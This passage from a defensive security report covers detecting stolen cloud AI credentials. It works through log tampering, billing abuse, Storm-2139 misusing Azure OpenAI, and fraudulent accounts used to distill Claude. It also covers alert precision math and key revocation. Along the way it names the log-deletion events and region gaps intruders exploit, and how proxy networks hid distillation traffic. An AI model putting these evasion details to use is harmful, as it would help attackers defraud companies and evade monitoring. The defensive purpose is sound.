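Bedrock also publishes counts of `bedrock-runtime` invocations and tokens through CloudWatch, whether or not the owner stores prompts. These counts don't identify the caller, but they can show that entries are missing from the invocation log. For example, 1,200 invocations between 02:00 and 08:00 with no matching log entries suggest that someone turned the log off.

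Intruders with enough permissions can do this deliberately. They can delete a log's settings or change them so that the log records less:

| Log | Events to watch | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock invocation log | `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | CloudTrail's records of common calls, without the prompts |
| CloudTrail trail | `StopLogging`, `DeleteTrail`, `UpdateTrail`, `PutEventSelectors` | The 90-day history of management events |
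| Azure RequestResponse log | `Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/delete` or `/write` | The activity log's record of the change |
| Google Cloud Data Access log | `SetIamPolicy`, if it changes the audit settings | Admin Activity logs |

For Bedrock's invocation log, the `Put` event is harder to judge than the `Delete` event, because it can mean that someone turned logging on, sent the records somewhere else or stopped storing text. An administrator may do any of these for a good reason, so a defender has to compare the new settings with the old ones. An SCP can restrict logging changes to one administrative role.

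An intruder may also delete stored logs without changing any settings. Sending logs to a separate AWS account makes this much harder, because permissions in the first account don't automatically apply to the second.

Region settings can leave gaps in the logs even without tampering. A CloudTrail trail can cover one region or all of them. If the insurance company logs prompts only in `us-east-1`, a thief who uses `us-west-2` leaves no prompts to examine. The company can collect audit events from all regions and block model calls in those it doesn't use. If it can't block them, it can check the bill by region, though this can reveal misuse only after the fact.

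Sometimes there are no hosted model calls to find. Google reported that suspected members of a group it calls UNC6508 installed a downloadable model inside victims' cloud environments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The model ran on the victims' computers, so the attackers avoided some of the monitoring by commercial AI services. A search for Bedrock calls would miss this activity, so a defender would have to look for new servers, unusual use of graphics processors, or large file downloads.

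### Charges without matching calls

Even complete logs on the victims' side would not have shown model calls by the attackers who linked their own projects to victims' billing accounts. Duggan, who wrote about the case in October 2026, doesn't name the cloud, but the description fits Google Cloud, where projects and billing accounts are separate. A project contains the resources and most of their logs, while a billing account pays for one or more projects. Someone with permission to link projects to a company's billing account can charge it for a project the company doesn't own.

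Duggan doesn't say how the victims found out. Google Cloud keeps audit logs for billing accounts as well as for projects, so a defender should search both sets of logs for new links between projects and billing accounts.

The company can also compare the projects on its bill with the projects it owns:

```
for each project on today's bill:
    if project is not in the company's project list:
        alert "unknown project on our bill"
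```

This check needs no baseline and works even if the attackers spend very little. It will raise a false alarm if the company has agreed to pay for a partner's project or bought a business whose projects aren't on the list yet. The company should also limit who can link projects to its billing account. Developers who only use existing projects don't need that permission.

Other billing changes can also be signs of unauthorized access. In one case from Google's November report, attackers switched hijacked accounts to pay-as-you-go plans and then ran expensive models, according to InternetUA's *Google попередила про небезпечну схему атак, через яку компанії втрачають великі гроші* (2026). The finance department may receive a plan change as a routine notice, so someone has to forward it to security staff.

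A bill is weak evidence when the account normally spends little. FOTC, a company that resells cloud services, says fixed budget alerts can miss a huge percentage increase in a small account because the dollar amounts start small. If a test account goes from $2 a day to $80, its spending has risen fortyfold, but a $500 alert won't trigger until the seventh day. FOTC sells a cost-monitoring product, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on which product is used. A bill doesn't help if the usage is free, as METR's was.

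### What the provider can see

The company that runs the model has its own records, and it can compare accounts belonging to different customers. But it usually doesn't know which people each customer has approved.

| Question | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Does this employee have permission to use the model? | Yes, from its own list | Usually unknown |
| Does the call belong to a current project? | Yes, if staff record project numbers | Usually unknown |
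| Has this address used other customers' keys? | Unknown | Can check |
| Do unrelated accounts share a payment card? | Unknown | Can check |
| Are many accounts sending similar prompts? | Only within its own accounts | Can check, if its privacy terms allow |

For example, the provider might see requests from one address using the keys of an insurer, a school and a game studio within an hour. Each customer would see only its own key used from a new address. The provider would have much stronger evidence of theft, unless the address belongs to a contractor who works for all three.

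The provider has less evidence of misuse when the developer at the insurance company borrows `report-builder` to call a model, because the call comes from the company's office and the account is in good standing. Only the company knows that the role is meant for moving files.

#### Storm-2139

Microsoft used legal action as well as technical evidence against a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used customer credentials exposed in public sources to get into accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI. They altered what the services would produce and resold access. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

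In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website the network depended on. By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and identified two more people in the United States, whose names it withheld.

The case shows that attribution can go well beyond what a customer's log records. After the seizure, members discussed the lawsuit in channels Microsoft was monitoring and speculated about each other's real names. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One sender claimed that a proxy had more than 3,500 users and that the thefts from Azure might amount to millions, but Microsoft doesn't confirm either figure.

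Microsoft also doesn't say how many keys were stolen, how many victims there were, or how it first detected the theft, so the case can't show how well a provider detects stolen credentials from its logs. A victim working alone would have had trouble getting as far, because Azure's log shows little about calls made with an API key.

#### Anthropic's fraudulent accounts

Some unauthorized use involves no stolen credentials and no customer who could notice it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The method, distillation, trains a model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely use it on their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibited this use, and Anthropic didn't sell access to Claude in China.

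| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Across all three campaigns, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. That isn't an alarming number for one customer, so a per-account limit could easily have missed many of them. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which implies between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges per account.

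Anthropic found the connections by comparing accounts. It doesn't publish a formula, but the surprisal used for baselines can also score a detail that two accounts share:

`weight = -log2(share of all accounts with this detail)`

If one in 100 accounts uses a popular VPN address, sharing that address provides 6.6 bits of information. Sharing a payment card used by 40 accounts out of a million provides 14.6 bits, because the card is much rarer. A university or a legitimate reseller might also pay for 40 accounts with one card, so the provider needs to compare how the accounts behave.

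Anthropic could also compare the accounts by their prompts. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability, look much more like someone collecting training data. A large company testing a model could also send repetitive prompts, but it would be unlikely to divide them among accounts under false identities.

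The operators tried to hide these connections. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks also divide their traffic between Anthropic's service and other cloud platforms, so a provider that looks only at its own traffic may miss part of a campaign. Anthropic has responded by sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies.

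Monitoring over time also showed that when Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A detector that monitors one customer might treat a sudden switch to a new model as ordinary drift. The same switch by a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts is better evidence of common control, although many real customers also try a new model on its first day.

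Anthropic competes with the three companies and used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. It expresses high confidence in its attribution but hasn't published the underlying records or how many legitimate accounts it wrongly flagged. That same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google also reported more attempts that month to copy its models through ordinary access, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). These reports make the general pattern more credible, but they don't confirm who controlled each of the 24,000 accounts.

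#### Getting a provider's warning to the customer

A provider can also detect stolen keys by what people do with them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which a politically motivated hacker used stolen API keys to target several victims. In a case like this, the provider can trace the harmful activity to the key even if the key's owner hasn't noticed anything.

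The owner still has to receive the warning and act on it. FOTC explains that, by default, abuse notices go only to the owner of the cloud environment, and the billing partner sees nothing until the customer gets in touch. Companies that buy cloud services through a reseller may not realize this and may assume the reseller is watching for abuse. If the registered address belongs to a developer who has left, the notice may go unread. A company can prevent this by using a shared security mailbox and sending it a test message every few months.

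## From anomaly to alert: false alarms, evidence and response time

A provider's warning usually identifies a key and describes what someone did with it. An alert from a company's own detector shows only that something looked unusual, so a person still has to find out whether it was theft. Because malicious calls are rare, most of these alerts can be false even if the detector flags only a small share of legitimate calls.

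### The base-rate argument

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also gives a positive result for about 10,000 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

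For model calls, the base rate is the share of all calls that are malicious before any detector has looked at them. It largely determines precision, the share of alerts that are real:

`precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 - b) × f)`

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of malicious calls the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate calls it wrongly flags.

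Suppose a company makes 2,000,000 model calls a day and 200 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones raises 190 real alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is under 1%. At five minutes per alert, the company would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days to check them all. Catching every malicious call would raise precision only to about 1%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one legitimate call in 10,500, for half the alerts to be real.

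Axelsson did the same calculation for a small group of computers that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day. He concluded that a detector there could raise at most about one false alarm per 100,000 events and still be useful. The anomaly detectors whose published results he examined had false alarm rates at least ten times that high.

Even a precision of 50% may be too low for the people who read the alerts. Axelsson found no experiments with security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

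### Judging identities instead of calls

A thief who uses a stolen credential usually makes many calls, so a detector can add up the evidence for each identity. Suppose the 2,000,000 calls come evenly from 500 identities, and the thief makes all 200 malicious calls using one of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each identity has about 40 wrongly flagged calls a day, with a standard deviation of about 6. The stolen identity has about 230 flagged calls in total, which is easy to notice. A thief who made only ten calls would add nine or ten flagged calls, which would look like ordinary variation.

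In practice, false alarms are unevenly spread. One library update can make every call from an identity look unusual, which would produce 4,000 flagged calls at once. A detector can avoid counting the same cause thousands of times by recording only whether a signal appeared for an identity on a given day.

Suppose one of the 500 identities is compromised, and a signal appears for 90% of compromised identities and 2% of innocent ones. On average, the signal produces 0.9 real alerts and about 10 false ones, a precision of about 8%. If the detector requires two independent signals of that quality, it catches 81% of compromised identities and wrongly flags 0.04% of innocent ones. That rate amounts to one false alarm every five days, and precision rises to about 80%.

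Working in odds gives the same result and makes it easier to add evidence. The signal is 45 times as likely for a compromised identity as for an innocent one (90% divided by 2%), so each independent signal of this strength multiplies the odds of compromise by 45. The odds start at 1 to 499 and rise to about 1 to 11 after one signal and about 4 to 1 after two.

This calculation assumes that one identity is compromised on the day in question. If that happens on only one day a month, the two-signal detector's precision over the month is about 12%, but it would raise only about six false alarms, which a small team can investigate. Requiring a third signal of the same quality would raise precision to 86% but lower the detection rate to 73%.

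### Signals that share a cause

Precision rises from 8% to 80% only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. A new address and a new network owner aren't independent. When an analyst connects through a hotel whose internet provider is new to the detector, the address is almost certainly new as well. If a new network owner causes false alarms for 2% of innocent identities, also requiring a new address removes almost none of them, so precision stays near 8%.

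Partial overlap also lowers precision. If the second signal also fires on half of the first one's false alarms, about five innocent identities a day trigger both, and precision is only 14%. A new network and a first listing of models make a better pair, though a new developer working from home could trigger both.

A company can use its own logs to measure how often two signals misfire together. Checking 500 identities once a day for 30 days gives 15,000 checks. If two independent signals each misfire on 2% of checks, both should misfire on about six of the same checks. If both misfire on 120, they probably share a cause, and the company shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

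AWS's guide *Detecting multi-stage attacks on AWS* recommends combining signals with facts that only the company knows, such as who should use a resource and when staff normally make changes. It suggests setting a volume threshold above the 95th percentile of a normal week. A threshold at exactly that level would flag about 5% of normal periods, so the guide also suggests checking the caller against a list of expected users. CloudTrail events can take 5 to 15 minutes to reach the log service, so the guide recommends searching the last 30 to 60 minutes but matching events by when they occurred.

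The way a detector combines signals also affects how many attacks it catches. Canale found that, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, adding up the scores caught 2% of attacks in the simulated company. The risk-score formula described earlier caught 10%, and giving less weight to rules that fired often raised this to 49%.

### Measured performance

Canale's results also show why a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. Fixed patterns applied to single events found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day in a company of 200 people. The best combination of tuned rules, behavior baselines and links between identities found 71% within the limit of ten false alarms a day. Such a limit is harder to keep when thresholds must be set in advance. When Canale set thresholds on some simulated companies and tested them on seven others, the combined detectors exceeded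 the limit in two to four of them. When the company was made ten times larger, the share of attacks that one combined detector could find within the limit fell from 62% to 32%.

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested whether language models could find suspicious logins. They generated login records on a test network and condensed them into 75 short descriptions, 51 of anomalous behavior and 24 of normal behavior. One reads "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP." They gave the descriptions and a list of seven suspicious patterns to three small models from 2024 and 2025. For comparison, they ran the rule-based monitor Wazuh and the statistical detector in OpenSearch, a log-search program.

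The table shows their results and what the same error rates would mean for 500 identities with one compromised:

| Detector | Anomalies found | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision with 1 in 500 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.6% | 4.2% | 97.2% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31.4% | 0% | 100% | Unknown |
| Wazuh | 31.4% | 4.2% | 94.1% | 1.5% |
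| OpenSearch | 25.5% | 0% | 100% | Unknown |

Precision was high in the test largely because 68% of the descriptions were anomalous. Henshaw and Karmakar chose that mixture to study missed attacks and acknowledge that it doesn't match normal traffic. The two false-alarm rates of 0% are also uncertain, because a detector that raises no false alarms in 24 normal cases could still have a true rate of up to about 12%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.0095%, a tester would need about 31,500 legitimate calls without a false alarm.

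Llama's lead over Wazuh and OpenSearch would probably be smaller on raw logs. Whoever condensed the records had already connected the failed logins with the successful one, which is a large part of detection. GPT-OSS gave only 22 answers in the required format, 21 of them correct, so most of its misses came from unusable output.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) uses data closer to the logs that matter here. It tests an isolation forest on synthetic CloudTrail records, 15% of them attacks, and reports 94.4% precision and a 91.2% detection rate. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. At the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would be 16% if one identity in 500 were compromised, and under 1% if one call in 10,000 were malicious.

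The test also favored the detector. Pandey and colleagues gave it the share of records that were attacks, 15%, which a real company wouldn't know. They also labeled the records by ranges of a risk score built from the same features the detector used. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) instead used activity from one real AWS test account, and warns that its results may not carry over to other organizations. Its scores were too low when an actor deliberately spaced out their calls, and too high when administrators did routine maintenance with unfamiliar tools.

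Figures from companies' live systems are rare. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for companies' AI agents, reports that analysts at one company labeled 34% of the system's alerts as real and malicious, 17% as real but harmless, and 49% as false. The harmless ones came mainly from the company's own security testers. These figures show that a live system can reach a useful precision, but they don't show how many attacks it missed.

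### Tests of commercial products

As with insider misuse, there doesn't seem to be a public benchmark for detecting stolen credentials or other unauthorized calls to hosted AI models. The closest independent test of commercial products is MITRE's evaluation (2025), which included attacks inside a cloud for the first time. Eleven security companies took part, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reported that several participants claimed 100% detection. The evaluation had only two scenarios, so a perfect score doesn't show how a product would handle other attacks or how many false alarms it would raise in a year of normal work.

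In *A hard look at GuardDuty shortcomings*, McCarthy ran six simulated attacks against Amazon's GuardDuty, mostly thefts of stored data and secrets, and none triggered an alert. McCarthy then ran AWS's own test program, and GuardDuty raised the expected findings for eight of the 11 attacks that ran successfully. Tracebit, which sells decoy resources as an addition to GuardDuty, published the tests. They predate AI Protection and included no model calls, so they can't show how well GuardDuty detects LLMjacking.

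AWS publishes no detection or false-alarm rates for its two model findings. It supports its broader claims with its own figures, such as the drop in alerts it reported in 2021, and with tests of other threats. In one test, commissioned by AWS, the security company Foregenix compared GuardDuty with other products on network attacks. Foregenix chose the attacks, which makes the comparison more credible, but a network attack looks very different from a valid call with a stolen key.

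Having staff stage thefts with test credentials, as in the insider scenarios, would be a more relevant test, but a few exercises give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detector catches 18 of 20 staged thefts, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

### Triage of one alert

Triage is the quick investigation used to decide what to do about an alert. Suppose the insurance company's on-call investigator gets an alert at 03:27 about `chat-widget`, the website's IAM user. Someone has used its key from a new network, listed the models in two regions and called one of them. If the alert had come from GuardDuty, the investigator might not have seen it. GuardDuty's model findings start at Low severity, and McCarthy notes that common advice for reducing GuardDuty's noise includes excluding all Low findings.

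**Owner and recent changes.** The investigator first identifies the credential and the function it called, as AWS (2026) recommends. The key ID begins with `AKIA`, which marks a long-term key. According to the company's records, the web team owns the key. The team's on-call engineer says nobody released new software or changed the server that night, and the security team confirms that it isn't running a test.

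The source address belongs to a hosting company that the insurer doesn't use. The website's server is still making its usual calls, so the program hasn't just moved. When temporary credentials are used outside AWS, AWS advises suppressing the finding if someone trusted owns the address and denying access if the address is malicious. An investigator often can't tell which at first, and a suppression rule would also hide later alerts, so it is safer to leave the finding open until someone confirms the owner.

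The investigator searches for everything the identity did before and after the alert, then for other identities that used the same address, which can show whether the thief has more than one key. New users and access keys matter most because the company would have to revoke those too.

Calls from the new address have reached ten a second. If each costs two cents, the company is losing $720 an hour. The investigator has to estimate the loss from call and token counts, because the bill won't show it for hours.

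The engineer's answer changes the earlier odds of theft, which were about 4 to 1 if the alert combined two independent signals. If owners can explain four out of five innocent alerts, a lack of explanation is about five times as likely after a theft as after an innocent alert. That raises the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The unfamiliar hosting company shouldn't raise them further, because the new network already helped trigger the alert.

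A language model could do some of this work, but Canale's results suggest that it shouldn't be free to close any alert. Models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. Rare, severe signals and alerts with very high risk scores went straight to a person, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, this reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks it was given to assess, but in three new runs it missed four of 23.

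### Revoking keys and sessions

The right way to cut off a thief depends on the credential:

| Credential | How to stop it on AWS | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| IAM user's access key | Make the key inactive | Temporary sessions already created with it can continue |
| Long-term Bedrock API key | Make it inactive, reset it or delete it | The user may have other keys |
| Short-term Bedrock API key | Deny `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken` to the identity that made it | This blocks all Bedrock API keys for that identity |
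| Role session | Deny requests from sessions issued before the current time | A thief who can still take on the role can start a new session |

Of the options for long-term Bedrock keys in AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, making a key inactive is usually the best first step because the company can reverse it if the alert turns out to be false. The company can't make a short-term key inactive this way, and AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* warns that a company can't prevent an identity from generating one. However, short-term keys soon expire and work only in the region where they were generated, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*.

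To end live sessions, a company can attach a policy that denies every request whose `aws:TokenIssueTime` is earlier than the time the policy is attached. Legitimate programs can continue once they get new sessions. AWS advises waiting for the policy to reach all regions, checking CloudTrail for further activity, and then replacing any credentials that are compromised or recently created. The policy should stay in place for 36 hours, because an old session that hasn't expired could start working again if the policy is removed sooner. The policy doesn't stop a long-term key used directly, because such a key has no issue time.

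Blocking a whole role can affect many servers. AWS's instructions for stolen server credentials also include a narrower policy that names one role session. On EC2, this blocks one server's credentials while the other servers keep working. Elastic recommends also looking for ordinary access keys under the IAM user that AWS creates for a Bedrock API key. If an intruder has added one, revoking only the Bedrock key leaves the intruder with access to the account.

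### Delay, quotas and spending caps

In McCarthy's test, GuardDuty's findings took a median of 15 minutes to appear, and the fastest took about five. Some of that delay comes from CloudTrail. AWS puts CloudTrail's delay at 5 to 15 minutes, while Tracebit measured an average of about two and a half.

The table compares delays at two hourly costs, based on METR's average loss of about $29,000 a day and the $100,000 a day that Google's worst cases exceeded:

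| Time until someone stops the thief | At $1,200 an hour | At $4,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $300 | $1,050 |
| One night (8 hours) | $9,600 | $33,600 |
| A weekend (64 hours) | $76,800 | $268,800 |

An alert ten minutes sooner saves at most $700 here, while having someone available at weekends could save over $260,000. A small company that can't have someone on call every night may gain more from automatic limits than from a faster detector.

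Quotas limit how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute, which limits losses even when nobody has detected the theft. Sysdig's worst case of $46,080 a day assumed that a thief used the full quota in four regions. If a company needs only one region and blocks the other three with a service control policy (SCP), the worst case falls to $11,520 a day. Keeping the quota close to what the company needs also reduces the possible loss. But a quota limits only the rate of use, so a thief who stays within it can continue indefinitely.

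A spending cap may take effect late. AWS recommends its Budgets tool for such caps and Cost Anomaly Detection for spotting unusual spending. Budgets relies on billing data that AWS typically refreshes every 8 to 12 hours. At $4,200 an hour, a thief could spend about $50,000 in the 12 hours before a $500 cap took effect. A gateway is a better place for a strict cap because it can count tokens as it forwards requests and refuse the next request once the cap is reached. That cap doesn't apply to calls that bypass the gateway.

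### When to block automatically

Some evidence is strong enough for automatic action. For example, an exact match with a published key is very unlikely to be a mistake. Wiz reported that since August 2025, AWS has applied a quarantine policy to the IAM user behind any long-term Bedrock key published in a public GitHub repository. AWS also opens a support case and emails the account's main address to notify the customer.

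Anomalies are much less certain. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. A company can make a rough version of this decision by comparing the expected cost of waiting for a person with that of a mistaken block. Blocking immediately is cheaper when:

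`p > D / (D + L × W)`

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *D* is the cost of a mistaken block, *L* is what the thief costs the company per hour, and *W* is the number of hours until a person can decide. If the theft is real, the company must interrupt the service anyway to replace the key, so *D* counts only when the alert is false.

The next table uses invented costs for a mistaken block and a loss of $4,200 an hour:

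| Service | Cost of a mistaken block | Minimum probability if a person needs 8 hours | If a person needs 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test account | $100 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Website chat | $5,000 | 13% | 83% |
| Claims processing | $200,000 | 86% | 99.5% |

With no one on duty overnight, an alert based on one signal (8% precision) would justify blocking only the test account. An alert based on two independent signals (80% precision) would also justify blocking the website chat. If someone can decide within 15 minutes, even 80% precision isn't quite enough to justify blocking the chat. In both cases, a person should decide whether to block claims processing, because a mistaken block costs so much. The formula includes only financial losses, so if the stolen credential can also read customer records, waiting does more harm than the formula shows.

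Pandey and colleagues propose a response between doing nothing and cutting off access. Their system gives each session a risk score, restricts it at 80 or more, and asks for an extra login check between 50 and 80. Thefts in their test scored 81.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of thefts would fall below 80 and get at most the extra check. An employee with a phone can complete that check, but a program such as `chat-widget` can't answer a login prompt. A temporary rate limit is a better middle step for programs, because it reduces the loss without stopping the service completely.

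A narrower block can also reduce the harm from a mistake. For `chat-widget`, the company could first deny model calls from every address except the website server's. The chat would keep working, and the thief would lose access from outside. The web team could then create a second key, install it on the server, check that the chat still works and deactivate the old key. If the thief controlled the server, the address restriction would not stop them, and the company would have to take the server offline before giving the program a new key.
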